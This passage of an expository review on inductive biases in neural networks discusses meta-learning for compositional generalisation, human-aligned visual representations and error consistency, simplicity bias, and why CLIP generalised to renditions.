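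Failing at nine repetitions fits the limit that Lake and Baroni had already described. The failure at four is more damaging, because four lies between lengths the network had learned. Nobody has tested people on these commands, and people made many mistakes on the original ones. Still, it is hard to imagine someone learning to repeat a colour three or five times but not four. The network seems to have learned to combine functions similar to those it was trained on, which is a narrower bias than applying any function to anything.

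Goodale and Mascarenhas also argue that even perfect answers would not have met the original challenge. Lake and Baroni do not explain why their training should produce systematic behaviour, and nothing in the method guarantees that it will. This objection matters if the network is meant to explain the human mind. It matters less if the aim is to build a machine that handles new combinations, in which case the gaps in the network's behaviour are the bigger problem.

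### Moving and turning shapes

*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a simplified form of François Chollet's spatial puzzles. Each puzzle has its own hidden rules for changing coloured objects on a 10 × 10 grid. In one puzzle, objects of a certain shape rotate clockwise, objects of a certain colour move one cell to the right, and objects near a certain other object grow to the left. The network gets six examples of single changes and six of two changes together. It then has to predict what happens to an object that meets all three conditions.

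A transformer with 5.7 million parameters was trained on about 83,000 such puzzles. The test puzzles combined three changes that were each familiar from training but had never occurred together. The network produced exactly the right grid in 78.3% of cases, and averaged 86.7% over four ways of dividing the puzzles between training and test. The general language models GPT-4o and o3-mini scored only 1.0% and 0.5%, but they are older models and had not been trained on thousands of these puzzles. An 8-billion-parameter model specialised in Chollet's puzzles scored 0.7% at first and 78.2% after further training on the examples in the test puzzles, which suggests that a little relevant training can make up for a lot of missing meta-training.

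The method therefore works outside language, but the new combinations were only one step beyond the examples. When Mondorf's team trained and tested networks without the examples of two changes together, average accuracy fell to 21.0%. When they left out the examples of single changes instead, it fell only to 75.3%. The networks were much better at adding a third change to a familiar pair than at combining three changes they had seen separately.

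### Distilling a prior into a network

In these experiments the researchers chose the practice tasks by hand. A more systematic way is to express a prior as a Bayesian model and draw the tasks from it. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, did this for formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a precise rule. For example, the language "one or more copies of AB" contains AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. Their Bayesian model builds rules from a small set of operations, such as joining and repeating, and assigns higher probability to rules with fewer operations.

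They drew thousands of languages from this model and used them to choose an LSTM's starting parameters $\theta$. For each language, a copy of the network trains on some strings and then takes a test on others. With a single training step, the procedure is

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}}(\theta').$$

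$L_{\text{train}}$ and $L_{\text{test}}$ measure the errors on the two sets of strings, and $\eta$ and $\beta$ set the step sizes. The first update is ordinary learning. The second changes the starting point so that the next copy will learn better. Unlike Lake and Baroni's network, this one keeps adjusting its parameters on each new task, so it can learn words that were not in its earlier training.

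On 56 new formal languages, the network learned from about as few examples as a Bayesian learner designed for the purpose. The same network with ordinary starting parameters needed roughly ten times as many examples. The Bayesian learner took between a minute and seven days per language, while the network took at most two and a half minutes.

English is a much harder test of the bias. The practice languages had at most 10 symbols, while the English data consisted of 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to their children, with a vocabulary of about 17,000 words. McCoy and Griffiths measured perplexity, which is lower when a network predicts the next word better. With all the data, the prepared network scored 19.67, barely better than the ordinary network's 19.75. For small networks trained on a thirty-second of the data, the scores were 51.2 and 57.4. Preparation helped most in small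 networks with little data and large networks with a lot, perhaps because a large network needs more English to adapt what it learned from the artificial languages.

The prepared network was also better at recognising correct sentences with several nested phrases, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". The practice languages included repetition as an operation, so this is a case of a bias helping with tasks other than those that taught it. But the benefit was limited. On one of the sentence tests, the two networks scored almost the same (73.3% and 73.2%) once the researchers left out the nested sentences.

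### Is it really a prior?

Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, deny that this procedure gives the network a prior. A Bayesian learner weighs the prior against the data throughout learning, whereas McCoy and Griffiths' network only gets a good starting point and then learns from the data alone. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training on each new language after 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well's team continued to about 55 passes, the network fitted the training strings more and more closely but got worse at predicting new ones.

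The critics also question the measure of success, which looked only at the 25 most common strings in each language, many of which would have been in the training data. In one of the languages, each string is some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings with up to 16 As, the network had a perfect score on the original measure, but the longest string it ended correctly had 38 As. Training on 100,000 strings raised this only to 45. A learner that had found the rule would have no limit, and the Bayesian learner did find it.

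These tests used one of the 40 networks McCoy and Griffiths published, which differ only in their random starting points. After training on only ten strings, none with more than four As, the network could correctly end strings that had as many as 51. It did not learn the exact rule, but it generalised well beyond its examples, which counts in the method's favour.

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz propose in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (2025) that a network trained on artificial languages acquires useful mechanisms, such as a way of counting, instead of a general preference for simple rules. These mechanisms would give it a favourable starting point, which is still an inductive bias even if it isn't the prior that the researchers specified. The proposal could explain why this training helps with some parts of English and not others.

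### Borrowing people's descriptions

Nobody has written down a prior for most human assumptions. In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases in machines*, Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) looked for one in the way people describe things. They first collected patterns that people find natural on a 4 × 4 grid of red and white tiles. One person after another guessed the colour of a hidden tile, assuming that the pattern followed a very simple rule, and each guess became part of the pattern for the next person. They then trained a network on these patterns and used it to generate control patterns with similar statistics.

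The test was a game in which the player had to uncover all the red tiles and as few white ones as possible. People did better on the human patterns than on the controls, while a meta-trained agent did better on the controls, even though it was trained only on human patterns.

Kumar's team then gave the agent an extra job during training. Besides playing, it had to predict a vector $\psi$ that encoded someone's description of the pattern, so that training minimised

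$$L_{\text{game}} + c\,\|\hat\psi - \psi\|^2,$$

where $\hat\psi$ is the agent's prediction and $c$ sets how much the extra job counts. With descriptions that people had written, the agent did better on new human patterns than on controls, as people do. Automatic descriptions that listed the position of each red tile did not have this effect. The researchers found the same contrast with computer programs that draw the patterns. Programs helped the agent become more human-like if they could reuse routines for common shapes, but there was no clear effect if they spelled out every move. The useful ingredient therefore seems to be abstraction, such as calling a pattern a "U shape", whether it comes in words or code.

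However, human descriptions made the agent worse on the control patterns. The human bias helped with patterns that people find natural but hurt with others, much as assumptions about princesses misled the players of Dubey's game. The experiment doesn't show whether the agent would apply these abstractions beyond small grids.

### Writing the rule down first

In *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to teach language models the more general habit of working out a rule before answering. In their method, CoDI, one model sees a few solved examples of a task and writes down a rule, a procedure and a note on where the rule applies. It doesn't see the new question, so it can't copy the answer to the most similar example. A second model, which never changes, then uses the written rule to answer the question.

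For example, three solved problems might describe walks that end where they began, and the new question might describe a walk that doesn't. An untrained model picked the most similar example and copied its answer, "yes". The trained model wrote a rule for tracking the walker's position, which led to the right answer.

No one has to supply correct rules for the main stage of training, although the model first learns the format from rules written by a larger model. It then receives a reward of

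$$R = G\,(1 + \beta C),$$

where $G$ measures how much more accurate the second model's answers are than usual for that task, $C$ is the average probability it gives to the words of its answer, and $\beta$ sets how much this confidence counts. Good rules therefore earn more if they also make the second model confident.

Wang and colleagues tested this mainly on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with tasks from BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection. Accuracy rose from 29.3% to 64.7% on in-distribution tasks, but only from 53.3% to 63.0% on out-of-distribution ones. On MATH-500, a separate set of mathematics problems, it rose from 63.1% to 76.2%. Meta-training the model to answer directly from examples, without writing rules, gave 28.7% accuracy on the out-of-distribution tasks, well below the model's accuracy before meta-training.

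This is the broadest transfer of any method here, and a rule-writer with 4 billion parameters beat an untrained one with 32 billion. But the gain on BIG-Bench was more than three times as large on familiar kinds of task than on unfamiliar ones, and the researchers built both sets of tasks by the same procedure. Without the confidence term, out-of-distribution accuracy was 53.7%, almost the same as before training. In another language model's ratings, the written rules became better at stating procedures and constraints but worse at drawing analogies and continuing patterns.

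## Does making a model resemble people make it more robust?

So far, researchers have had to choose which human assumption to build in. They can avoid that choice by training a model to agree with people, hoping it will pick up their assumptions. If those assumptions make people robust, models that resemble people more closely should be more robust. A model can resemble people in what it treats as similar, in the mistakes it makes, or in having parts that imitate the brain.

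### Agreeing about what is similar

In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) measure how closely a network resembles people with questions such as "Is a dog more like a wolf than like a table?" A network's alignment with people is the share of these questions that it answers the same way they do.

To work out how alignment affects learning, they imagine a teacher who describes a new object to a student only by answering such questions. If the student's view of similarity differs from the teacher's on a share $\epsilon$ of the questions, the teacher might as well be speaking over a noisy line that reverses that share of the answers. Each answer then carries

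$$C = 1 + \epsilon\log_2\epsilon + (1-\epsilon)\log_2(1-\epsilon)$$

bits of useful information. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ this is 0.53 bits, so the student needs about 1.9 answers for each useful bit. At 0.3 it needs 8.4, and at 0.5 the answers are worthless. Above 0.5 they become useful again, because a student who knows that 90% of the answers are reversed can simply turn them round. The theory therefore predicts a U-shape, with learning from a few examples easiest at very high and very low alignment.

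Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 image models with more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. Models with high or low alignment were better at learning new categories from a few examples than models with medium alignment. The most aligned models also did better on sketches, artistic renditions and photographs that most networks misclassify. Both results held after adjusting for accuracy on ImageNet, which all the models had trained on. However, the test of the U-shaped pattern in category learning put its lowest point at the models' average alignment, while the theory puts it at 50% agreement, so the data support the theory less directly than the matching shape suggests.

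"Alignment with Human Representations Supports Robust Few-Shot Learning" concludes that alignment is often sufficient for robustness but not necessary. But the models it compared also differed in design and training method, and either could have produced both the alignment and the robustness. Testing whether alignment is the cause requires changing a model's alignment and measuring whether its robustness changes too.

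### Teaching networks what people find similar

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) uses a method called AligNet to make vision models represent images more as people do. The method starts from an odd-one-out game in which 12,340 people saw three pictures at a time and chose the one least like the other two. They gave 4.7 million answers about 1,854 pictures.

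The researchers first fitted a teacher network to these answers. They used SigLIP, a large model trained on images and captions, which turns picture $i$ into a vector $x_i$. Leaving SigLIP itself unchanged, they learned a transformation $x_i' = Wx_i + b$ and measured the similarity of two pictures as $S_{ij} = x_i' \cdot x_j'$. The probability that pictures $i$ and $j$ belong together, which makes $k$ the odd one out, is

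$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}.$$

If a dog and a wolf have a similarity of 3 and each has a similarity of 1 to a table, the teacher picks the table as the odd one out with a probability of 79%. Training adjusted $W$ and $b$ to match both people's choices and an estimate of how divided people would be over each triplet. The teacher's agreement with people rose from 44.2% to 61.7%. Guessing would give 33.3%, and the maximum possible is 66.67% because people disagree with one another.

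Next, the team used the teacher's vectors to sort ImageNet's photographs into clusters, then drew ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. The teacher labelled each triplet with the three probabilities.

Finally, the team fine-tuned other vision models, the students, to reproduce these probabilities by minimising

$$\sum_{\text{triplets}}\ \sum_{\text{pairs}} p \log\frac{p}{q} \;+\; \lambda\,\|\theta - \theta^*\|^2,$$

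where $p$ is the teacher's probability for a pair and $q$ the student's. The last term keeps the student's parameters $\theta$ close to their original values $\theta^*$, so that it doesn't forget what it already knew. The teacher is needed because there are so few pictures with human answers. When the team fine-tuned students directly on those answers, their ability to learn ImageNet categories from one example nearly always got worse.

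AligNet reorganised the students' representations. One network had placed lizards near plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds, but afterwards placed them near other animals. The students also became more accurate. With one labelled picture per category, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. Every model improved on BREEDS, which tests, for example, whether a classifier that has learned "dog" from Dalmatians recognises poodles. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they fool networks, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

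The gains were smaller when the images themselves were altered. Average accuracy rose by 1.8 points on corrupted photographs and 1.4 on artistic renditions, but the SigLIP students got slightly worse on both. This makes sense, because knowing that lizards are animals doesn't help a model much if noise hides the lizard.

### How much of the gain comes from people?

AligNet gives its students extra training and access to a stronger model, either of which could help even without human judgements. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with a teacher not fitted to people's answers. For the student ViT-B, agreement with people in the odd-one-out game was 34.9% before this training, 47.5% after training with the unfitted teacher and 60.5% after training with the fitted one. So the human data made the students more human-like.

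Fitting the teacher made much less difference to learning from one example. Most of the improvement also appeared with the unfitted teacher, and the researchers attribute it largely to the teacher model and the training method. The fitted teacher did better in 80 of 110 comparisons, a small but statistically significant advantage. Random triplets worked much less well than triplets drawn from clusters.

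The team reports this control for one-shot accuracy but not for BREEDS or ImageNet-A, so it is unclear how much of the robustness gain comes from human judgements. Some students did better than the teacher on one of the BREEDS tests, which Muttenthaler and colleagues take as a hint that the human data matter there. But BREEDS is made from ImageNet categories, so the students had probably seen both Dalmatians and poodles during fine-tuning, with labels that tended to group them together. A network trained from scratch on the triplets alone did about as well as the other students on two of the four BREEDS tests, although it was far worse than them at learning from one example. The BREEDS results are therefore weaker evidence of generalisation to new conditions than they appear.

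### Measuring whether two observers make the same mistakes

A model that shares people's sense of similarity might still fail on different pictures. Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann proposed a way to check this in *Beyond accuracy* (2020). Their measure, error consistency, is how far two observers fail on the same individual items, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

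$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of items that both observers get right or both get wrong, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent.

Suppose Ann and Ben each recognise 80 of 100 pictures. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 64 pictures and both wrong on 4, so $p_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.68. They actually both fail on 12 pictures, and each fails on 8 that the other recognises. That leaves 72 that both recognise, so $p_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.84 and $\kappa$ is $0.16/0.32 = 0.5$. If they had failed on the same 20 pictures, $\kappa$ would be 1.

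Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret a $\kappa$ of 0.5 between two equally accurate observers as the value that would result if one copied half of the other's successes and failures and was independent on the rest.

They also show that the measure penalises a model for being more accurate than people. Suppose a network recognises 95 of the pictures, and Ann also failed on the five it gets wrong. Its errors overlap with hers as much as possible, but $p_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.85, $p_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.77 and $\kappa$ is 0.35. A network that made no errors would score zero. Klein and colleagues recommend using pictures that people get right about half the time, which removes this problem.

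### More accurate than people, with different errors

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, used error consistency to compare people and networks. They collected 85,120 responses from 90 people on 17 out-of-distribution datasets, including sketches, silhouettes, noisy pictures and rotated ones. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of 16 categories. The researchers gave the same pictures to 52 models.

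The best models were more accurate than people on 12 of the 17 datasets. People might have done better with more time, because the brief display was meant to limit them to a single quick pass of visual processing. The models' errors still differed clearly from people's, and on those 12 datasets more robust models did not make more human-like errors. On the other five, which included sketches and silhouettes, people were still more accurate, and a model's accuracy predicted almost perfectly how consistent its errors were with people's.

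Part of this pattern probably comes from how error consistency is calculated. The highest possible value rises as a model's accuracy approaches human accuracy from below, then falls once the model passes it. Even so, models of similar accuracy could differ in their error consistency with people. Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images, was far more accurate than people overall but had low error consistency with them, while CLIP, trained on 400 million images with captions, had much higher error consistency.

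The networks mostly made the same errors, even when their designs were very different. Geirhos and colleagues suggest this is because the networks had learned the same shortcuts from similar training data. In support of this, two networks of the same design, trained on very different images, agreed less than two networks of different designs trained on the same images.

Klein and colleagues later calculated that even with 400 pictures, a 95% confidence interval for error consistency can be about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and models in the 2021 study. After reanalysing the full data, they concluded that this gap is probably real but that many of the differences between models could be due to chance.

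### Matching distortions by how hard they are for people

Averaging over all distortions mixes pictures that people recognise easily with some that nobody can recognise. Xu and colleagues therefore replaced the usual settings for noise or blur with a scale based on human accuracy. On this scale, a distortion is out-of-distribution for people to the extent that it makes them less accurate than they are on clear pictures. For an accuracy of $a$, let $l = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$. The score for a distortion is

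$$\Delta = \frac{\bar l_{\text{distorted}} - \bar l_{\text{clear}}}{s_{\text{clear}}},$$

where the bars denote averages over people and $s_{\text{clear}}$ is the standard deviation for clear pictures. For clear pictures, the average of $l$ was 2.14, or about 89% accuracy, and the standard deviation was 0.28. A distortion that lowers everyone's accuracy to 70% therefore scores about −4.6, and one that lowers it to 50% scores −7.6, whether it is blur, noise or something else.

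The scores fell into four groups. Xu and colleagues ranked 31 models in the two groups where comparing errors is informative. They averaged error consistency with a measure of how often a person and a model give the same wrong answer, then divided that average by the agreement between people.

| Group | Human accuracy | Which models' errors were most like people's? |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Close to that on clear pictures | Not ranked, because there are few errors to compare |
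| Near-OOD | Moderately lower | Vision-language models and convolutional networks, ahead of vision transformers |
| Far-OOD | Much lower, but mostly above chance | Vision-language models and vision transformers, ahead of convolutional networks |
| Extreme-OOD | At chance | Not ranked, because the pictures are unrecognisable |

No model agreed with people as well as people agreed with one another. The models' ranking also depends on difficulty, so a model that resembles people on slightly distorted pictures may not resemble them on badly distorted ones. On heavily blurred or noisy pictures, the error consistency between convolutional networks and people was close to zero.

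The rankings don't show that a network's design is responsible for its rank. The vision-language models were trained on captions and much more data, and the researchers say they can't separate the effects of design from those of training. Their scale also matches conditions by how difficult they are for people, not for models. Vision transformers were often more accurate than the other networks in the easier conditions, which alone could have lowered their error consistency. The level of human agreement is also uncertain, because there were only four people for each distortion setting.

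### Which category gets mistaken for which?

Observers who misclassify the same pictures can still make different errors. For example, one might often mistake cats for dogs but rarely dogs for cats. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) measured such imbalances in people and networks on 12 kinds of altered picture. People showed some imbalance in 71% of category pairs and networks in 54%, but when an imbalance occurred, it was more than three times as large for networks. People's wrong answers were spread over many categories, while the networks' tended to fall into a few, which changed from one kind of alteration to another.

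Some networks trained on distorted pictures were more accurate than people and had about the same overall amount of imbalance. But their errors were not organised like people's, because their imbalances were weaker and covered fewer pairs. In a separate analysis, the models that rank highest on error consistency, including CLIP, showed an imbalance in only 50% of pairs, compared with 92% for people, but their overall amount of imbalance was larger.

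It isn't clear that the human pattern helps with generalisation. In simulations with accuracy held equal, broad and weak imbalances preserved more information about the true category than a few strong ones. In the real data, accuracy mostly explained the link between imbalance and how well a system kept that information under distortion.

### Borrowing from the visual cortex

A designer can also copy part of the brain and let the network learn its own judgements. VOneNet, which Joel Dapello and colleagues introduced in 2020, replaces the first layers of a convolutional network with a model of V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual signals. Neurons in V1 respond to edges and stripes at particular angles and widths. VOneNet has 512 channels of similar detectors, with properties drawn at random from the ranges measured in real neurons, and it adds noise to imitate the neurons' variability.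 The detectors are a hard bias because they stay fixed during training, while the rest of the network learns as usual.

*Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), a survey, describes a remarkable improvement in resistance to tiny adversarial changes. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) argues that a front end modelled on V1, the primary visual cortex, helps only if it represents images as V1 neurons do. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) finds a further benefit from modelling the stages of vision before the cortex. The researchers in these studies change the network's structure directly, so their results are better evidence of causation than a correlation across existing models would be.

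But the V1 model's noise and fixed detectors could protect a network for reasons that have little to do with the brain. One later system combines several versions of the model, each adapted to a particular kind of corruption or attack. People have only one visual cortex, so this system becomes more robust by departing from the human design.

### Is resemblance necessary or sufficient?

A model does not have to resemble people to be robust, at least on distorted pictures. Noisy Student was more accurate than people but did not share their errors. The same was true of some of the networks that Caglar and colleagues tested, although those networks had trained on distorted pictures, which covered some of the test conditions.

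A model that gave the same answer as a person to every distorted picture would be exactly as robust as that person, but partial resemblance does not guarantee this. Adversarial training, for example, made networks more human-like on the older test of shape bias, but Geirhos and colleagues found that the more strongly they trained a network this way, the worse it coped with ordinary distortions. Turning the pictures by 90 degrees cut its accuracy by 50%.

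Resembling people can still help when it gives a model something the task requires. AligNet's human-like categories seem to help when a new picture shows an unfamiliar member of a known category, and V1-like detectors help against tiny changes to pixels. Neither result supports a general rule that more human-like models are more robust. A designer has to know which human trait suits the expected change in conditions.

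## Can data, scale and a network's own biases do the work instead?

The rival view is that building human assumptions into a machine is mostly wasted effort, because a general-purpose network with enough computing power and varied data will learn the assumptions it needs.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known case for this view is Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which argues that over 70 years of AI research, two general methods, search and learning, have repeatedly overtaken programs built on human knowledge. The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Twenty years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words and the human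 vocal tract.

Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Built-in knowledge helps at first, but then progress levels off, and the knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make extra computation harder to use. Sutton argues against building in knowledge such as simple ideas about space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries. The first three are close to Spelke's list of core knowledge, and objects are central to Goyal and Bengio's programme.

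The history is striking, but it mostly concerns performance under fixed conditions, such as chess, where the rules don't change between training and test. Sutton's essay also accepts some built-in structure, since the vision networks it praises used convolution. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that designs with even less built-in structure have since largely replaced convolutional networks, which supports Sutton's prediction. But the no-free-lunch theorem shows that any learner still needs some inductive bias, so the rival view depends on ordinary networks already having a good one.

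### A preference for simple functions

The main candidate is simplicity bias. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes evidence from Valle-Pérez and colleagues that networks have this bias even before training. When a network's parameters are set at random, the function it computes is much more likely to be simple than one chosen at random from all functions. In the lamp example, such a network would tend to produce "always dark" far more often than an irregular pattern of lit and dark settings. Training adds to the effect. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reviews several findings that networks learn simple, smoothly varying functions before complicated ones.

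Simplicity bias can help a network with millions of parameters do well on new examples, but it can also lead the network to favour a shortcut, as in the cow problem. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested how strong this bias can be.

They measured a cue's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to classify examples as accurately as the cue allows. If all positive examples lie to the right of a point and all negative ones to the left, one piece is enough. If the two classes alternate in five bands, the boundary needs four. They then trained networks on data with one simple cue and many banded ones, where every cue predicted the answer perfectly on its own.

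One study tested which cues networks used by shuffling one cue across the test examples, so that it no longer predicted the answer. Shuffling the simple cue reduced the networks to guessing, while shuffling all the complex cues made essentially no difference. The study also used pictures with a handwritten digit above a photograph. In one class, a zero always appeared with a car, and in the other, a one always appeared with a truck. Here too, the networks used the digits and ignored the vehicles.

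The bias can also reduce accuracy on familiar data. In another experiment, Shah's team made the simple cue useless for a tenth of the examples. A learner that relies on this cue has to guess on that tenth, so it can get at most 95% right, while one that uses the banded cues can still get 100%. The networks relied on the simple cue anyway. Neither combining several networks nor adversarial training solved the problem.

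Simplicity bias seems milder with ordinary photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that the extreme results came from partly artificial datasets, where cues are easier to define. The networks that Burgert's team tested on photographs used shape, texture and colour, though not equally. Shah's experiments therefore show that simplicity bias can make a network ignore a reliable cue, but not how often this happens in practice.

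### When another bias does better

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether simplicity bias suits every problem by altering the activation function, which each unit in a network applies to its total input before passing on the result. The usual choice, ReLU, passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Teney's group had earlier traced much of the simplicity bias to ReLU. They had also found that making a network wider increases its capacity without changing its biases, so a larger network will not necessarily have better biases.

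The researchers let the data choose the activation function. They represented it as a line with about 50 adjustable bends. An inner loop trained a network with the function held fixed, and an outer loop then adjusted the function to improve the network's results on other data. Each round began with new random parameters, so the function could not simply adapt to one particular network. To measure how complex the trained networks were, the team followed each network's output $f$ along straight paths between pairs of training examples and averaged

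$$\int_{x_1}^{x_2} |f'(x)|\,dx,$$

which adds up all the rises and falls. An output that climbs steadily from 0 to 1 scores 1. One that climbs to 1, drops back to 0 and climbs again scores 3.

On four standard image classification datasets, learned activation functions were hardly better than ReLU, and some closely resembled an already popular smooth version of it. But on 16 tabular datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and the learned functions closed the gap. A small change in a table, such as a different day of the week, can change the answer abruptly, which favours a less smooth function. On 22 small arithmetic and algorithmic tasks, a single function learned from all of them raised average accuracy from 19.9% to 61.5%.

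Teney's team also used the digit-and-photograph test with ten classes. A ReLU network relied entirely on the digits, so it scored no better than chance (10%) when only the photographs gave the answer. A network with an activation function learned for the purpose used the photographs much more. However, the team had chosen this function using examples where only the photographs were informative, so they had supplied the knowledge of which cue to trust. With long training, the network also went back to relying mainly on the digits.

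In a follow-up, *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to transformers, adjusting the functions inside the network separately for each of several small tasks. On some tasks, such as adding four-digit numbers, the adjusted networks learned two to three times as fast. On a task that involved copying a sequence of symbols, a standard transformer trained on sequences of up to 10 symbols failed completely on longer ones. A better way of encoding positions helped, and adjusting the functions as well raised accuracy further on sequences of 16 to 20 symbols. The team had used sequences of up to 15 symbols to choose the functions, so a few longer examples shaped the bias even though the final network never trained on them.

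Few of these gains carried over from one algorithmic task to another, and many of the adjusted transformers did worse than the standard one on other tasks. The standard transformer therefore looks like a good compromise, which roughly fits Sutton's view. But it is not the best design for every task, and its bias is inadequate for copying longer sequences.

### Where CLIP's robustness came from

The strongest practical evidence for data comes from CLIP, the image-and-caption model that handled unusual pictures far better than earlier networks. Measuring that advantage takes some care, because a model that is more accurate overall is usually more accurate on shifted data too. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) explains that researchers found a roughly linear relationship between the two accuracies across common image classifiers. Effective robustness is a model's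 accuracy on shifted data beyond what this relationship predicts:

$$\text{effective robustness} = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}),$$

where $\beta$ is the line fitted to ordinary models.

Suppose that ordinary models with 70% accuracy on familiar photographs get 46% on sketches, and those with 80% get 54%. The line is $\beta(a) = 0.8a - 10$, with both accuracies in percentage points. A new model that scores 85% on photographs and 58% on sketches does better than all of them on sketches, but the line predicts 58%, so its effective robustness is zero. Another model scores 75% on photographs and 65% on sketches. The line predicts 50%, so its effective robustness is 15 points.

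CLIP learned from captions, used a different training objective and had far more images than earlier models, and any of these differences might explain its unusually large effective robustness. Fang and colleagues tested these explanations in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022). Switching from ImageNet's pictures to YFCC, a collection of photographs from Flickr, changed robustness substantially. They conclude that the choice of training distribution mattered most and that captions, the objective and the size of the training set had little or no effect. Captions still helped indirectly, by making it easy to assemble a varied training set.

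Varied data might have helped CLIP by teaching it to cope with kinds of picture it had never seen, or by including the kinds of picture used in the tests. An earlier study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed close copies of the test images from the training data, and CLIP still did well. But many other drawings, paintings and similar renditions remained.

In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan's team removed renditions from CLIP's training data. They trained a classifier to separate natural photographs from renditions and used it to extract 57 million photographs from LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. A CLIP model trained only on these photographs did much worse on renditions. They conclude that CLIP's original success came from having seen renditions in training, not from an ability to generalise to new kinds of image.

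How CLIP learned to recognise sketches matters a lot for the rival view, though not for someone who only needs a model that recognises them. Scale worked here mainly by making the test conditions familiar, which leaves open how the model would handle conditions that the web does not cover. That familiarity also weakens the comparison with people, who have seen plenty of drawings too. Effective robustness can't settle that question, because it compares models by their accuracy on ImageNet, which was not CLIP's training distribution.

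### When a rule is simpler than memorising

New combinations are a better test of whether data can produce generalisation, because researchers can keep particular combinations out of training. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, used multilayer perceptrons, which are plain networks with no attention, slots or other special structure. Each task combined up to $K$ of $M$ possible modules into a function

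$$f(x) = \Omega\,\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k z_k \Theta_k x\Big),$$

where $\Theta_k$ is the matrix of numbers that defines module $k$, $z_k$ is its strength and $\Omega$ is shared by all tasks. The network received $x$ and a description of the task, and had to produce $f(x)$. The test tasks used combinations that never occurred in training.

With enough training tasks, the networks handled the new combinations almost perfectly. The number of training tasks they needed grew much more slowly than the total number of possible tasks. Larger networks also did better when they had enough data, even though they can memorise more. It didn't matter much how the researchers described the task. With 16 modules and up to three per task, the networks' outputs accounted for at least 95% of the variation in the correct outputs, whether the description was a list of modules, a sentence or a few solved examples.

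Simplicity bias may be the reason. Choosing three modules from 16 gives 560 combinations, and choosing three from 32 gives 4,960, so a network that memorised each combination would need about nine times as much capacity. Redhardt and colleagues prove that a network can compute the rule with a number of neurons proportional to the number of modules, so doubling the modules at most roughly doubles the network. The more combinations there are, the simpler the rule is compared with memorisation. The proof doesn't show that training will find the rule, but the experiments suggest that it often does.

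However, networks failed if a module was missing from the training tasks, or if one group of modules never appeared together with the rest. They also did worse if a few modules were rare, but not if a few were especially common. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) similarly found that, for images, the variety of combinations made the difference, not the amount of data. Kapl and colleagues found the same when they compared slots with dense representations. Uselis and colleagues also tested CLIP and DINO, two large pretrained models, and both did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect overall.

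Li and Webb's November 2026 study, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026), shows more directly how variety can stop a network from relying on a shortcut. They trained small transformers on two rules, ABA and ABB. The network is given three words that follow one of the rules, then two new words, and has to add the word that completes the pattern. After "cat pen cat dog cup" the answer is "dog", and after "cat pen pen dog cup" it is "cup".

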